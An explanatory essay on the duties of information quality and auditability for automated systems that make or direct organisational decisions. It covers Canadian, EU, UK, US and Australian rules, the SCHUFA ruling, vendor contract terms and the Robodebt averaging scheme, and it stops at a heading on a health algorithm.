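# Information quality and auditability duties for AI systems that make or direct organisational decisions

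## What the duties are and which systems they cover

An automated decision system is software that makes decisions for an organisation, or that produces scores, rankings or instructions that people there follow. Companies and public bodies use such systems to choose whom to interview, whom to lend to, which benefit claims to pay and which accounts to close, and some firms use them to set business strategy. The people who design, train and run these systems have two duties. They must supply information that is relevant, accurate, free of unfair bias and secure, and they must keep the decision process open enough for outsiders to audit it and hold someone responsible. No single law sets out both duties in full for every organisation. Parts of them appear in credit reporting, data protection, anti-discrimination and administrative law, and in professional codes with no legal force.

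### A hiring case

A fictional employer has 1,000 applications for one kind of job and licenses a screening tool from a vendor. The tool scores each application from 0 to 100 and sorts the list by score. The 200 highest-scoring applicants go forward to interview, and the other 800 get a rejection email.

The vendor here is the provider, the organisation that develops the system, or has someone develop it, and supplies it under its own name. The employer is the deployer, which uses the system for its own decisions. The applicants are the affected persons, because the decision changes their income or opportunities. Either the vendor or the employer can hold two further roles. The designer specifies what the system should do, and the trainer chooses its data and trains or adapts its model.

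Whether the tool makes the decision or only directs it depends on how the employer sets it up. If the employer fixes a cut-off score and the software emails a rejection to everyone below it, the software makes the decision. If a recruiter picks 200 people from the ranked list, she decides and the software directs her. How strongly it directs her depends on how she uses the list. She might read all 1,000 applications and treat the score as one factor among several. More likely, she starts at the top and stops at 200, and the other 800 people are rejected because of their scores without anyone at the company looking at their applications.

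The duties have to cover systems that direct decisions as well as systems that make them, because otherwise an organisation could avoid the duties by saying that a human made the final decision. *When is a decision automated?* describes a tool that the UK Home Office used between 2015 and 2020 to sort visa applicants into three risk levels, with nationality as one factor. The government's defence was that the tool did not make the final decision. That may be true, but the tool could still direct the decision if the officer saw the risk level before forming a view of the file. The EU's Court of Justice was stricter in its 2023 ruling on SCHUFA, a German credit bureau. De Cooman explains in a French-language commentary that the bureau's scoring is itself a decision under EU data protection law when the lender bases its own decision almost exclusively on the score. A recruiter who accepts the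 200 top-ranked applicants without reading their applications puts the employer in much the same position as that lender. The records therefore have to show what the human did with the score.

### Where information enters the system

Information gets into the hiring tool at three points, and different people control each one.

The first is training, in which the vendor builds its model from examples called training data. These might be past applications and hiring outcomes from dozens of other employers. If those employers seldom hired people with career gaps, the model can learn to score such applicants lower.

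The next step is configuration, in which the employer enters the job requirements, weights the criteria and sets the cut-off. If someone in personnel ticks "degree required" for a job that needs no degree, every applicant without one is put at a disadvantage, even though the vendor's model may be working correctly.

Finally, the tool uses input data about each applicant: the résumé, test answers, and anything it retrieves from elsewhere. A program that misreads one date can record five years of experience as five months.

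An applicant who complains about a rejection will rarely know whether the system misread a date, had a wrong setting or was trained on faulty data. The employer can correct a misread date in a minute, but correcting a wrong setting means scoring all 1,000 applications again. Faulty training data may require a new model for this employer and every other customer of the vendor.

### The parts of each duty

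Information is relevant if it bears on the decision. A typing test is relevant to a job with a lot of typing, but the applicant's postcode almost never is. Information is accurate if it is true, and complete and current enough for the purpose, so a licence that lapsed last year should not count as valid.

Absence of unfair bias is a separate requirement because relevant and accurate information can still be unfairly biased. For example, an accurate record of whom managers promoted over the past decade has some bearing on who does well at the firm, but it also reflects any prejudices those managers had. The requirement is that neither the information nor the system's use of it puts a group at a disadvantage that the job does not justify.

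Security means that nobody without authority can read, change or destroy the information. For a decision system, tampering matters as much as leaks, because someone who can alter the training or input data can alter the decision.

Auditability depends on records. A log is the automatic, time-stamped record of what the system did. Provenance is the recorded origin of a piece of data and what anyone did to it afterwards. A decision record is everything the organisation kept about one decision so that someone can reconstruct it later. For a rejected job applicant, it would include the model version, the employer's settings that day, the résumé as the tool parsed it, the score, and what the recruiter did next.

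Explanations must also be faithful, meaning that they name the factors that actually produced the decision. A plausible story written afterwards does not qualify. Finally, external auditors must have access to the system and its records, because they cannot do an audit without it. An external audit is an examination against stated criteria by someone independent of both the provider and the deployer.

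The duties of information quality and auditability are each nearly useless without the other. Suppose a hiring tool is fair, but the vendor deletes its scores after a week. If a rejected applicant of 58 then alleges age discrimination, nobody can establish that the tool was fair, and she has no more reason to believe it was than she had before. If instead the logs are complete but the tool scored her using another person's exam result, the organisation has a precise record of its error, but she still has no interview.

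Drawing on EU public law, Galetta and Hofmann (2023) similarly argue in *Evolving AI based automation* that authorities should give detailed reasons for automated decisions, especially about the information and data behind them, because any human review depends on those reasons. This seems right beyond the public sector too, since a reviewer who is given only a score has no reasoning to assess.

The two duties sometimes conflict. An auditor would like the employer to keep all 1,000 files for years, but keeping more files means that more can be stolen.

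### Auditability and its neighbours

Transparency, explainability and accountability are often used in place of auditability. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) distinguishes auditability from the first two. Transparency is the availability of information about a system's design, data, decision process and use. Explainability is the degree to which people can understand how the system works and reaches its results. Auditability is the capacity of a system, and of the processes around it, to undergo systematic and independent evaluation against a standard. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) gives two definitions of accountability. The social-science definition is an ordinary person's ability to hold an institution responsible, and the narrower technical one is the capacity to trace and justify decisions and to assign responsibility for them.

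A system can be auditable, at least for some questions, without being explainable. For example, an auditor can test a hiring tool for sex bias even if nobody understands its inner workings, by feeding it pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's apparent sex and comparing the scores.

An organisation can also be transparent about its AI systems without being very accountable for them. In November 2025 the Canadian government published a register of its AI systems, and Das and colleagues coded all 409 entries. The entries contained plenty about technical capability and efficiency but little about staff discretion, staff training, or how anyone handles uncertain outputs, which is roughly what a person would need to contest a decision. The researchers did not examine the systems themselves, so the finding concerns disclosure only. According to the Government of Canada's *Progress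 on AI in government*, the register was an early version that officials assembled from existing documents to gather feedback. This may explain some of the gaps.

### Where the duties came from

Information quality has been a legal duty for longer than auditability. In 1970 the US Congress passed the Fair Credit Reporting Act, which required credit bureaus to adopt reasonable procedures for the "confidentiality, accuracy, relevancy, and proper utilization" of the information they held on people. The Act let people learn the substance of their files and dispute errors. A lender or employer that turned someone down because of a report had to tell them so and name the bureau.

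Three years later an advisory committee to the US Department of Health, Education, and Welfare extended the idea from credit files to computerised records in general. Its report, *Records, Computers, and the Rights of Citizens*, proposed a code of fair information practice. The code would ban secret systems of personal records and let people find out what their records contained and correct them. It would also require record-keepers to ensure the data were reliable for their intended use and to guard against misuse.

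In 1980 the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, put these ideas into privacy guidelines that many national laws later followed. Under the guidelines' data quality principle, personal data should be "relevant to the purposes for which they are to be used" and, as far as those purposes require, accurate, complete and up to date. Another principle calls for reasonable safeguards against loss and unauthorised access, modification or disclosure. A third makes whoever controls the data accountable for compliance.

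Europe meanwhile developed a rule specifically about automated decisions. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right not to be subject to significant decisions based solely on automated processing. The Future of Privacy Forum (2022) traces the rule back through the EU's 1995 directive to a French data protection law of the late 1970s.

These texts mostly lacked a way to inspect the decision procedure. People with the right to see their own file can find a wrong date in it, but they can't tell from it that a tool scores women lower than men with the same record, because that pattern shows only across hundreds of files or in the model itself. In January 2017 the US policy council of the Association for Computing Machinery, the main professional body of computer scientists, issued a non-binding statement of seven principles on algorithmic transparency and accountability.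 The principle on auditability was that organisations should record their models, algorithms, data and decisions so that others can audit them where someone suspects harm. Another principle covered data provenance, so the statement included both duties. The council also held institutions responsible for what their algorithms decide, even when nobody can explain in detail how the algorithms reached those decisions.

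### Canada's directive

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, a binding policy for federal departments, is the most compact official statement of nearly all the duties. The government launched it in March 2019, required new systems to comply from April 2020, and amended it in 2021, in 2023 and, most recently, on 24 June 2025. The table compares the parts of the duties with the April 2023 text.

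| Part of the duty | What the department must do (2023 text) | Clause |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance and accuracy | Validate that data is "relevant, accurate, up-to-date" | 6.3.3 |
| Absence of unfair bias | Before launch, develop processes to test the data and the underlying model for unintended bias | 6.3.1 |
| Security | Keep data traceable and protected, control access to it, and assess risks during development | 6.3.4, 6.3.9 |
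| Records | Document the system's decisions | 6.2.8 |
| Explanation | Give affected people a meaningful explanation of how and why the decision came about | 6.2.3 |
| Outside review | Consult qualified experts and publish their review, or a summary, before launch | 6.3.5 |
| Access for auditors | Keep the right to test proprietary components and to let outside parties audit them | 6.2.5 |

The access clause is the one that private software buyers would most often benefit from having. A department that licenses a vendor's system must obtain and safeguard every released version and retain the right to test it for an audit, investigation or court case. If an employer signs a vendor's standard contract without such a term and someone later complains, the employer may be unable to inspect the tool it relied on.

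The June 2025 amendment kept this structure but changed the numbering, so peer review is now clause 6.3.7 and the right to test proprietary systems is 6.2.6. According to the government's summary, the amendment made systems and their impacts more transparent, strengthened the accountability of senior officials and enhanced testing and monitoring. The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), a draft from November 2024, proposed that the data-quality clause name both training data and input data, where the 2023 text has only data "collected for, and used by" the system. It also proposed that departments document complaints, unexpected impacts and every case in which a human overrides the system. Neither wording of the data-quality clause mentions configuration, the second of the three points at which information enters. Etemad (2026), in *SCITUS*,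 reports that departments had until 24 June 2026 to bring older systems into line with the amended directive.

The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* is a questionnaire that determines how much a department has to do. It has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 about safeguards, worth up to 75. The share of the risk points that a project collects places it in one of four levels: up to 25% is Level I, up to 50% Level II, up to 75% Level III, and anything above that Level IV. A project with at least 80% of the safeguard points has 15% deducted from its risk score. For example, a project with 90 risk points (53%) is at Level III, but the deduction lowers its score to 76.5 points (45%), which is Level II. In the 2023 text, a human must make the final decision at Levels III and IV, but not at Level II.

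Peer review begins at Level II. Under the Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems*, a department consults at least one expert at Levels II and III and at least two at Level IV. It should give them, among other things, the data's provenance, audit trails, evidence of bias testing and, where possible, access to the model. This is fairly close to an external audit, but the department chooses the reviewers, and they may assess the documents without reproducing the system's outputs. The department may also pay them, although the guide treats payment as a possible conflict of interest.

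Under the questionnaire's instructions, departments choose the lowest-scoring option when they do not know an answer, so on the risk questions an unknown risk counts as a low one. Peer reviewers check the questionnaire, but only for projects that scored Level II or higher, so they do not see a system that a department has wrongly scored at Level I, the lowest level. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for one claims-processing system show 30 risk points, which places it at Level I, so it requires neither peer review nor notice to clients. That score may well be right, but the main remaining check on it is that the public can read the published assessment.

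According to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, the directive covers systems that replace or assist human judgment. This includes full automation, where the system decides alone, and partial automation, where it contributes a score, summary or recommendation at any stage, even if an officer makes the final decision. The guide gives a résumé-screening tool that filters candidates for interview as an example of a covered system. Spam filters and programs that apply a clear statutory age limit are not covered.

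The directive covers a much narrower range of organisations and decisions. It applies to about 97 federal institutions, not including the Canada Revenue Agency, and only to administrative decisions, meaning those that affect someone's legal rights, privileges or interests. A system that advises on policy is therefore outside its scope, though the guide suggests voluntary compliance. If the fictional employer were a federal department, its screening tool would need an impact assessment before launch. But the employer is a private firm, and the directive does not bind companies, so its obligations depend on other laws, such as the EU AI Act if it hires in Europe.

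## Working out who owes which duty

A private company has no single text like the Canadian directive. It has to work out its obligations one decision at a time, because they depend heavily on what it uses the software for. Under EU law, an employer that uses a general chatbot to draft advertisements has few obligations, but it may take on the legal duties of a developer if someone in its personnel department asks the same chatbot to rank job applicants.

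The procedure has five steps:

1. List the decisions in which software plays a part.
2. For each decision, find out whether the system makes it or directs the person who does.
3. Name the provider and the deployer.
4. Find the laws that cover that kind of decision in the places where the affected persons live.
5. Assign each duty to someone who can perform it.

The list should start from decisions, because a list of purchased software would miss too many of them. The fictional employer's purchasing records would include its screening tool, but not the chatbot a manager uses when he or she pastes in performance notes and asks whom to promote.

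For the second step, the employer can compare the tool's rankings with what recruiters did. Suppose that in a typical round they interview 195 of the 200 highest-scoring applicants and only five of the other 800. The tool is then strongly directing the decision, whatever the recruiter's job description. Recruiters may still have exercised judgment and agreed with the tool because its rankings were good. The time they spent on each file helps show whether they did.

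The last step probably goes wrong most often. A company can make its head of personnel responsible for the quality of the training data, but she has never seen that data and may have no right to see it. The vendor's engineers can check it, but they don't know whether the job needs a degree. For the hiring case, a workable assignment might look like this:

| Duty | Who can perform it | What they need |
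|---|---|---|
| Check the training data | Vendor's training team | The provenance of the past applications |
| Justify the job requirements, weights and cut-off | Employer's hiring manager | Authority to change the settings |
| Check that the tool read each résumé correctly | Recruiter | The parsed file next to the original |
| Compare outcomes between groups | Employer's analyst | Scores, results and data on group membership |
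| Secure the model and the applicants' files | Vendor for its servers, employer for its accounts | Control over who has access |
| Keep the decision record | Both | Model version from the vendor, the recruiter's action from the employer |
| Explain a rejection | Employer | The factors behind the score, from the vendor |

### Scope and roles under the EU AI Act

Under Article 2, the AI Act covers providers that put AI systems on the EU market, wherever they have their offices (*AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026, a copy of the amended text from the law firm Osborne Clarke). It also covers deployers in the EU, and companies elsewhere if their system's output is for use in the EU.

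Most of the Act's duties apply only to high-risk systems. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026), which are not binding, describe two kinds of high-risk system. The first is AI in regulated products, such as the safety part of a medical device. The second is stand-alone systems whose purpose is listed in Annex III, which includes hiring and managing workers, credit scoring and deciding who gets public benefits. Closing a bank account is not listed, so a bank that closes accounts based on a fraud model's output is probably not using a high-risk system.

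A system on the high-risk list stays there when a person reviews its output. According to Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high risk AI system* (2026), the Commission's draft classifies a system by its intended purpose, which human review does not change. The employer's ranking tool is therefore high-risk even if a recruiter reads every application.

Exceptions cover systems that only do a narrow procedural task, improve work that a human has finished, look for departures from past decisions, or prepare for an assessment. A provider that relies on an exception must document its reasons, and systems that profile people don't qualify for any. The draft guidelines place résumé parsers and interview schedulers among the exceptions. This seems lenient for parsers, because one misread date can prevent an applicant from getting an interview before the ranking starts.

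Under the same draft, a tool that assigns tasks by availability or location is not high-risk, but one that uses reliability or responsiveness to customers is.

The Act divides the duties roughly by who controls what. Before the first sale, the provider manages the product's risks, writes its technical documentation, assesses its conformity with the Act or has it assessed, and registers it. The deployer manages the risks of its own use, for example by telling people about the system and assigning competent staff to oversee it. It is also responsible for the input data it controls. Configuration is harder to assign, because the provider decides which settings exist and the deployer chooses among them. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the regulation that amended the Act in July 2026, states in its recitals that a deployer's actions can also cause bias.

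### How a deployer becomes a provider

Under Article 25, a deployer takes on the provider's duties if it puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. The third is the easiest to do by accident. Data Protection Report gives the example of an organisation that builds an AI agent to sift résumés, and advises deployers to prevent such uses through policy and, ideally, technical controls.

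It is less clear how much change makes a modification substantial. The European Commission's *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines* lists planned guidelines on that question and on responsibilities along the AI supply chain.

The amended Article 25 also requires the original provider to give the new one enough technical documentation to assess compliance, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and provide targeted access for testing (official text reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). The original provider owes none of this if it clearly specified that nobody was to change its system into a high-risk one.

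This exception matters for general chatbots because a vendor can write "not for employment decisions" into its terms. An employer that still uses the chatbot to rank applicants then has a provider's duties, but lacks a provider's knowledge of the model and has no right under Article 25 to obtain it. It would be unwise to use a general tool for such decisions without first getting the vendor's written agreement to that use.

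### When the EU duties begin

The high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026 for stand-alone systems. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the amending regulation, appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July 2026 and entered into force three days later. Its new Article 113 sets two dates:

- 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in the Annex III list, which include the hiring tool.
- 2 August 2028 for high-risk systems built into regulated products.

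The European Parliament and Council give the reasons in the second recital: technical standards were late, and so were the national bodies that are to assess and supervise these systems.

The duties apply to a system already on the market before the relevant date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) explains that a provider that has lawfully sold one system of a given type and model before that date can keep selling that model unchanged. A vendor that releases its hiring tool in November 2027 could therefore supply it for years without meeting the high-risk requirements, as long as it does not have to redesign the tool significantly. Systems intended for public authorities lose this exemption on 2 August 2030, even if their design has not changed.

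Parts of the Act already apply to the employer. It has banned certain practices since February 2025, and providers and deployers must take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI.

### Article 22 and the SCHUFA ruling

Until December 2027, the most important EU rule specifically about automated decisions on people is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation. It applies only if three conditions are met, which the EU's Court of Justice set out in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the SCHUFA case. There must be a decision, it must rest solely on automated processing, and it must have legal effects on a person or affect them in a similarly significant way.

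If they do, the organisation may not take the decision unless an exception applies, even if the person has not objected. An exception applies if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, EU or national law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the organisation must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the decision. A law that authorises such decisions must contain its own suitable safeguards.

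The case began when a lender refused a loan to a woman, known in the proceedings as OQ, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA to tell her what data it held on her and to erase entries she said were wrong. SCHUFA gave her the score and described its method in broad terms. It refused to name the factors and their weights, which it regarded as trade secrets, and added that its customers made the actual decisions. The data protection authority of Hesse rejected her complaint, and she went to court.

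The Court of Justice held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court had found that a low score led banks to refuse a consumer loan in almost all cases. The judges were also concerned that, if only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, people could not get the explanation they had a right to. The bureau would not have to explain its scoring, and the lender generally lacks the information to do so.

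The ruling does not set a threshold for when a decision draws strongly on a score. A bank that refuses nearly everyone below a certain score clearly meets the test, but a bank that refuses 60% of them after a loan officer's review is a much harder case. The principle can apply well beyond credit. On the day of the judgment, Hamburg's data protection commissioner compared credit agencies with AI systems that do preparatory work for decisions, according to DataGuidance's *Hamburg*.

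A hiring vendor's position may differ from that of SCHUFA, the credit bureau. SCHUFA decides what data to collect and how to score people, so it is responsible for the scoring under data protection law. A vendor that scores applicants only on an employer's instructions is usually a "processor" acting for the employer, which makes the employer responsible for both the score and the rejection.

### Rules in other countries

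Outside the EU, the rules differ most in what brings a decision within them. The table gives the position in December 2026.

| Place | Law | Status | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK | UK GDPR, Articles 22A–22D | In force since February 2026 | Allows more solely automated decisions than the EU, with notice, human intervention and a right to contest; stricter for sensitive data |
| US, federal | Fair Credit Reporting Act | In force | Accurate files at credit bureaus; notice to people turned down because of a report |
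| California | Civil rights rules on employment | In force since October 2025 | Bans discriminatory use of automated systems; employers keep records for four years |
| California | Privacy rules on automated decisions | Businesses must comply from 1 January 2027 | Notice before use, access to information about the decision, and in many cases an opt-out |
| Colorado | SB 26-189, which replaced the state's 2024 AI Act | Starts 1 January 2027 | Documentation from developers; notice and reasons from deployers |
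| Illinois | Human Rights Act, as amended by HB 3773 | In force since January 2026 | Notice that an employer uses AI in employment decisions; no discriminatory effects |
| Australia | Privacy Act, as amended in 2024 | Starts 10 December 2026 | Privacy policies must describe automated decisions and the personal information behind them |

Whether the US credit reporting law applies depends more on the source of the information than on the degree of automation. An employer that scores applicants entirely from its own records is outside the law, but it may be covered if it buys a report on them from a company that compiles such reports. The UK rules depend on whether a human was meaningfully involved. The Australian duty is broader, since it also covers software that does something substantially and directly related to a decision a human makes. But it is also weaker, because it requires only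 a general description in a privacy policy, from which a rejected applicant learns very little about her own case.

Colorado's start date has already moved twice, from February to June 2026 and then to January 2027. A company should check the current text of any future rule before relying on its dates.

### Decisions that no automated-decision law covers

Most business decisions affect no identifiable person, or at least do not depend on information about one. If a system recommends a price for cement, picks a warehouse site or advises a company to leave the Spanish market, neither Article 22 nor the laws in the table apply. The system is also not high-risk under the AI Act, unless it performs some other listed function.

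A decision can harm many people and still fall outside these rules. If a strategy model compares production costs and recommends closing a factory with 600 workers, and the board agrees, the decision is probably outside all of them because the model evaluated none of the workers. If another system then ranks the workers for redundancy, that ranking is high-risk, even if it affects only ten of them. Other law, such as employment law and directors' duties, still applies to the closure, but it seldom requires anyone to keep the model's inputs or let an outsider examine them. A company that wants the protection of the two duties for such decisions has to adopt them itself, through internal policy and vendor contracts.

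### The deployer often lacks the evidence

An organisation may be unable to meet a duty that the law clearly assigns to it. The AI Act gives an affected person the right to an explanation from the deployer, but the vendor and its suppliers hold much of the evidence. Piernot's *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong* points out that several organisations often share control of an AI-assisted decision, since it can depend on more than one model, on outside data and software, and on the rules and people that act on the output.

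Ordinary logs don't solve the problem. According to Piernot, companies often record what goes into an AI service and what comes out, but not the model version, prompt, retrieved documents, thresholds or later processing that shaped the result. Vendors also update hosted models. If an applicant challenges a rejection from March and the vendor replaced the model in June, running her résumé through the tool again gives the new model's score, which may be quite different from the original.

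Article 25 of the AI Act requires a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and the companies that supply its components, so that the provider gets the information and technical access it needs. The amended Act allows fines for breaking this rule, but the rule does not cover the provider's dealings with deployers. An ordinary deployer receives instructions for use and some information about the system, and has to negotiate for evidence about a particular decision.

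### Contract terms that close the gap

In England, lawyers expect contracts to settle most questions about who owes which duty. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce is an expert group that issues non-binding statements on how English law applies to new technology. Its statement on liability for harm from AI concludes that AI needs no new principles of contract law, according to Clyde & Co's *The UK Jurisdictional Taskforce Legal Statement and European developments* (2026). The practical difficulty is allocating responsibility clearly among many suppliers when it's hard to trace who influenced an output. SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* lists warranties, indemnities and limits on liability as the usual means of doing this.

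Those terms settle who pays. An indemnity may reimburse the employer after it loses a discrimination case, but it does not tell the rejected applicant why she got a low score. The employer also needs terms that give it evidence, and it should negotiate them before it signs:

- The vendor names the uses it supports, including this one, and accepts the provider's role for them.
- The vendor discloses where the training data came from, the results of its tests, and known limitations and failure modes.
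- For every decision, the vendor records the model version, settings, prompt, retrieved documents, thresholds and later processing. It keeps these records for as long as someone can bring a claim and hands them over if the contract ends.
- The vendor gives notice before it changes the model and lets the employer test the new version first.
- When someone contests a decision, the vendor supplies the factors behind the score within a fixed number of days.
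- Regulators, courts and external auditors can examine and test the system under confidentiality terms, so that trade secrecy limits who sees the details but doesn't block the examination.
- The vendor corrects faults, reruns the affected cases and warns the employer about faults that other customers find.
- The vendor obtains matching rights from its own suppliers, because it can't pass on records that the maker of the underlying model never gave it.

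The employer has obligations under such a contract too. It should stay within the agreed uses, tell the vendor about errors, and record its own settings and staff decisions, since the vendor can't reconstruct those.

The evidence terms also make the payment terms more useful. The law firm Freshfields notes in its account of the taskforce's statement that an opaque system can make it hard to prove what would have happened without the alleged fault. An employer trying to recover its losses from a vendor may face this difficulty, and good records would help.

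### Should providers carry more of the duty?

A large vendor can refuse most of these terms, and a small employer may have no choice but to accept the refusal. The UK Parliament's cross-party Joint Committee on Human Rights made this one of its main complaints in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI*, published on 14 September 2026. The committee found "far too much freedom for the large and powerful technology companies" to pass liability on to deployers. It argued that deployers are often less powerful, have fewer resources and are not in the best position to identify risks or prevent harm.

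The committee attributed part of the problem to the law. Its press notice, *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (UK Parliament, 2026), explains that the UK laws that could apply to AI do so mainly when a system is deployed. Regulators have no power to test systems before release or to stop a release. The committee called for an AI Bill that places due diligence duties on everyone who designs, develops or deploys AI systems, based on each party's role and the severity of the risk. Rijo (2026), in *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers*, reports that the committee considered the EU's AI Act a possible starting point for defining those duties.

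There is a reasonable case for leaving many of the duties with deployers. The employer knows what the job involves, who applies, where it set the cut-off and whether recruiters read the files. A vendor with 500 customers can't check all of that, and the maker of a general model may not even know that someone is using it to hire. Deployers also choose whether to use a system, and they would have less reason to choose carefully if the vendor paid for every mistake. English negligence law already tends in this direction. According to Freshfields' summary, careless users and developers of narrow applications are more likely to be liable for foreseeable harm than foundation model developers whose models were used in unforeseeable ways.

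This argument is convincing for configuration, input data and staff conduct. It is much weaker for training data and model design, which the deployer cannot inspect, and a vendor that sells a tool specifically for hiring cannot plausibly claim that hiring was an unforeseeable use. The committee's principle that responsibility should sit with those best able to prevent the harm supports dividing the duties this way rather than moving them all to developers, which the committee's proposed graded duties would not do either.

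The UK government had two months to respond. The deadline passed without any commitments, according to *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights* by Privacy International, a campaign group that gave evidence to the committee. A British deployer's access to its vendor's evidence still depends largely on what it can negotiate.

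## Choosing information that is relevant to the decision

Once an organisation knows who owes which duty, it has to decide what information the system should use. Relevance depends on the question the organisation has to answer, the quantity the model predicts to help answer it, and the data used for that prediction. If any of these is poorly chosen, the decision can be wrong even though every record is correct.

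The fictional employer wants to know which applicants would do the job well. Nobody can measure that before they start work, so the vendor needs a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for job performance. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026) describes systems that convert the résumé and the job description into lists of numbers and score applicants by how similar the two lists are. The proxy in these systems is the résumé's similarity to the job description, and the data are whatever the software extracted from the two documents.

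The question is wrong if the employer needs cover for six months but asks a hiring tool to find people who will stay five years. The predicted quantity is wrong if an applicant can raise her score by copying phrases from the advertisement, since copying them does not make her better at the job. The data are wrong if the model uses irrelevant information, such as the applicant's postcode.

Irrelevant data are usually the easiest of these faults to find, because someone can read the list of inputs. It is harder to notice that a model predicts the wrong quantity, because vendors normally test how accurately it predicts the quantity they chose, and it can do very well on that test even if the choice was wrong.

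### What the law requires

Article 10 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to use datasets that are relevant, representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors, according to the summary in *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen et al., 2025). These qualities are judged against the system's intended purpose, so data that suit one use may be irrelevant to another. Providers must also state their assumptions about what the data are supposed to measure, which in effect requires them to justify any proxies they use.

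Article 26(4) requires deployers to ensure that input data are relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose, to the extent that they control those data. An employer that adds its own personality quiz to the vendor's tool must therefore ensure that the quiz is relevant to the job. The Act does not define "relevant". Both duties start in December 2027.

Article 5 of the General Data Protection Regulation already requires organisations to collect personal data for specified purposes and not to reuse them for incompatible ones. An employer that holds medical notes to administer sick pay would have great difficulty justifying their use in a model for promotion decisions. The data must also be "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary". The word "adequate" rules out deciding with too little data, although people mostly read the requirement as a limit on collecting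 too much.

### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme is the best-documented case of a government using an irrelevant quantity on a large scale. It involved no machine learning. The Department of Human Services wanted to find welfare recipients who had under-reported their earnings, and it automated a calculation that the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) sets out in steps:

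1. Take the person's income for the whole year from tax office records.
2. Spread it evenly over the 26 fortnights of the year.
3. Compare the average with what the person reported for each fortnight on benefits.
4. If the average is higher, invite the person to prove that they did not under-report.
5. If they fail to prove it, demand repayment.

Entitlement depended on what a person earned in each fortnight, and many recipients' earnings varied a lot. In a simplified example, a benefit pays A$600 a fortnight, less 50 cents for each dollar the recipient earns above A$150 in that fortnight. A woman has no work for 13 fortnights, truthfully reports no earnings and receives A$7,800. Then she finds a job, leaves the benefit and earns A$2,000 in each of the year's other 13 fortnights. Her earnings for the year total A$26,000, an average of A$1,000 a fortnight.

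| | Using her actual earnings | Using the average |
|---|---|---|
| Earnings per fortnight while on the benefit | A$0 | A$1,000 |
| Reduction in the payment | A$0 | A$425 |
| Entitlement per fortnight | A$600 | A$175 |
| Entitlement over 13 fortnights | A$7,800 | A$2,275 |
| Debt | A$0 | A$5,525 |

She received the right amount, but the calculation gives her a debt of A$5,525. Averaging can also understate a real debt. If a man draws the same benefit all year and doesn't report the A$2,000 he earns in each of three fortnights, he is overpaid by A$1,800, but averaging puts his debt at A$1,050. The tax office's figure is accurate in both cases, but it doesn't show when the person earned the money.

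Peter Whiteford, a social policy professor who wrote an expert report for the Robodebt Royal Commission, points out on Austaxpolicy that students were especially exposed because the tax year and the academic year do not coincide. Averaging works for someone with steady pay. According to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023), officials seldom used averaging before Robodebt, and usually did so with the recipient's agreement and other evidence that the result was reliable, conditions that Robodebt dropped.

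The department had evidence of the fault before launch. In its 2014 analysis, just over 95% of the debts calculated by averaging differed from the amount staff worked out by hand. Lawyers at the Department of Social Services also advised that year that these debts might not be consistent with the legislation. The March 2015 proposal to Cabinet did not mention averaging and stated that the way officials assessed income would not change.

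The scheme relied on recipients to correct its errors, but in a 2015 pilot about 60% did not respond to the department's attempts to contact them, far more than the budget had assumed. The reviews went back as far as the 2010–11 tax year, so those who did respond might need payslips from years earlier. In 2017, after heavy public criticism, the minister added a manual step before the system could calculate a debt by averaging. This could not fix the fault, because the calculation still used the average. From mid-2017 on, between 52% and 66% of debts involved averaging.

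A tribunal ruled in March 2017 that averaging was not sufficient evidence of a debt. The department did not appeal, but it kept using the method. The government stopped raising debts solely from averages in November 2019, two months after the Solicitor-General advised that the method was unlawful, and closed the scheme in June 2020. In March 2026 the National Anti-Corruption Commission found that two former officials had engaged in serious corrupt conduct, one by misleading colleagues who were preparing the Cabinet submission and the other by misleading the Ombudsman's 2017 investigation.

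Sources differ on how many people were affected. On the day the Royal Commission reported in July 2023, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese cited A$1.76 billion in unlawful debts against some 526,000 people, according to the transcript of *Minister Shorten press conference at Parliament House, Canberra*. Shorten, the responsible minister, cited 433,000 people identified in a Federal Court case and tens of thousands of others. *Accountability and justice*, an earlier report that called for the Royal Commission, also gives a figure of about 433,000, and adds that the government pursued some 381,000 of them for almost A$752 million, often through private debt collectors.

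The government later cancelled or refunded the debts and paid A$112 million in interest to settle a first class action. A court approved a further settlement in June 2026, and SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) reports that the scheme cost the government more than A$2.4 billion in total. The scheme had lost money even before that settlement. The Royal Commission found that it saved about A$406 million, not the A$4.8 billion budgeted, and cost A$971 million to run and wind back. The Commission also heard from the mothers of two young men who had died by suicide after the department pursued them for debts.

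### A health algorithm that predicted cost

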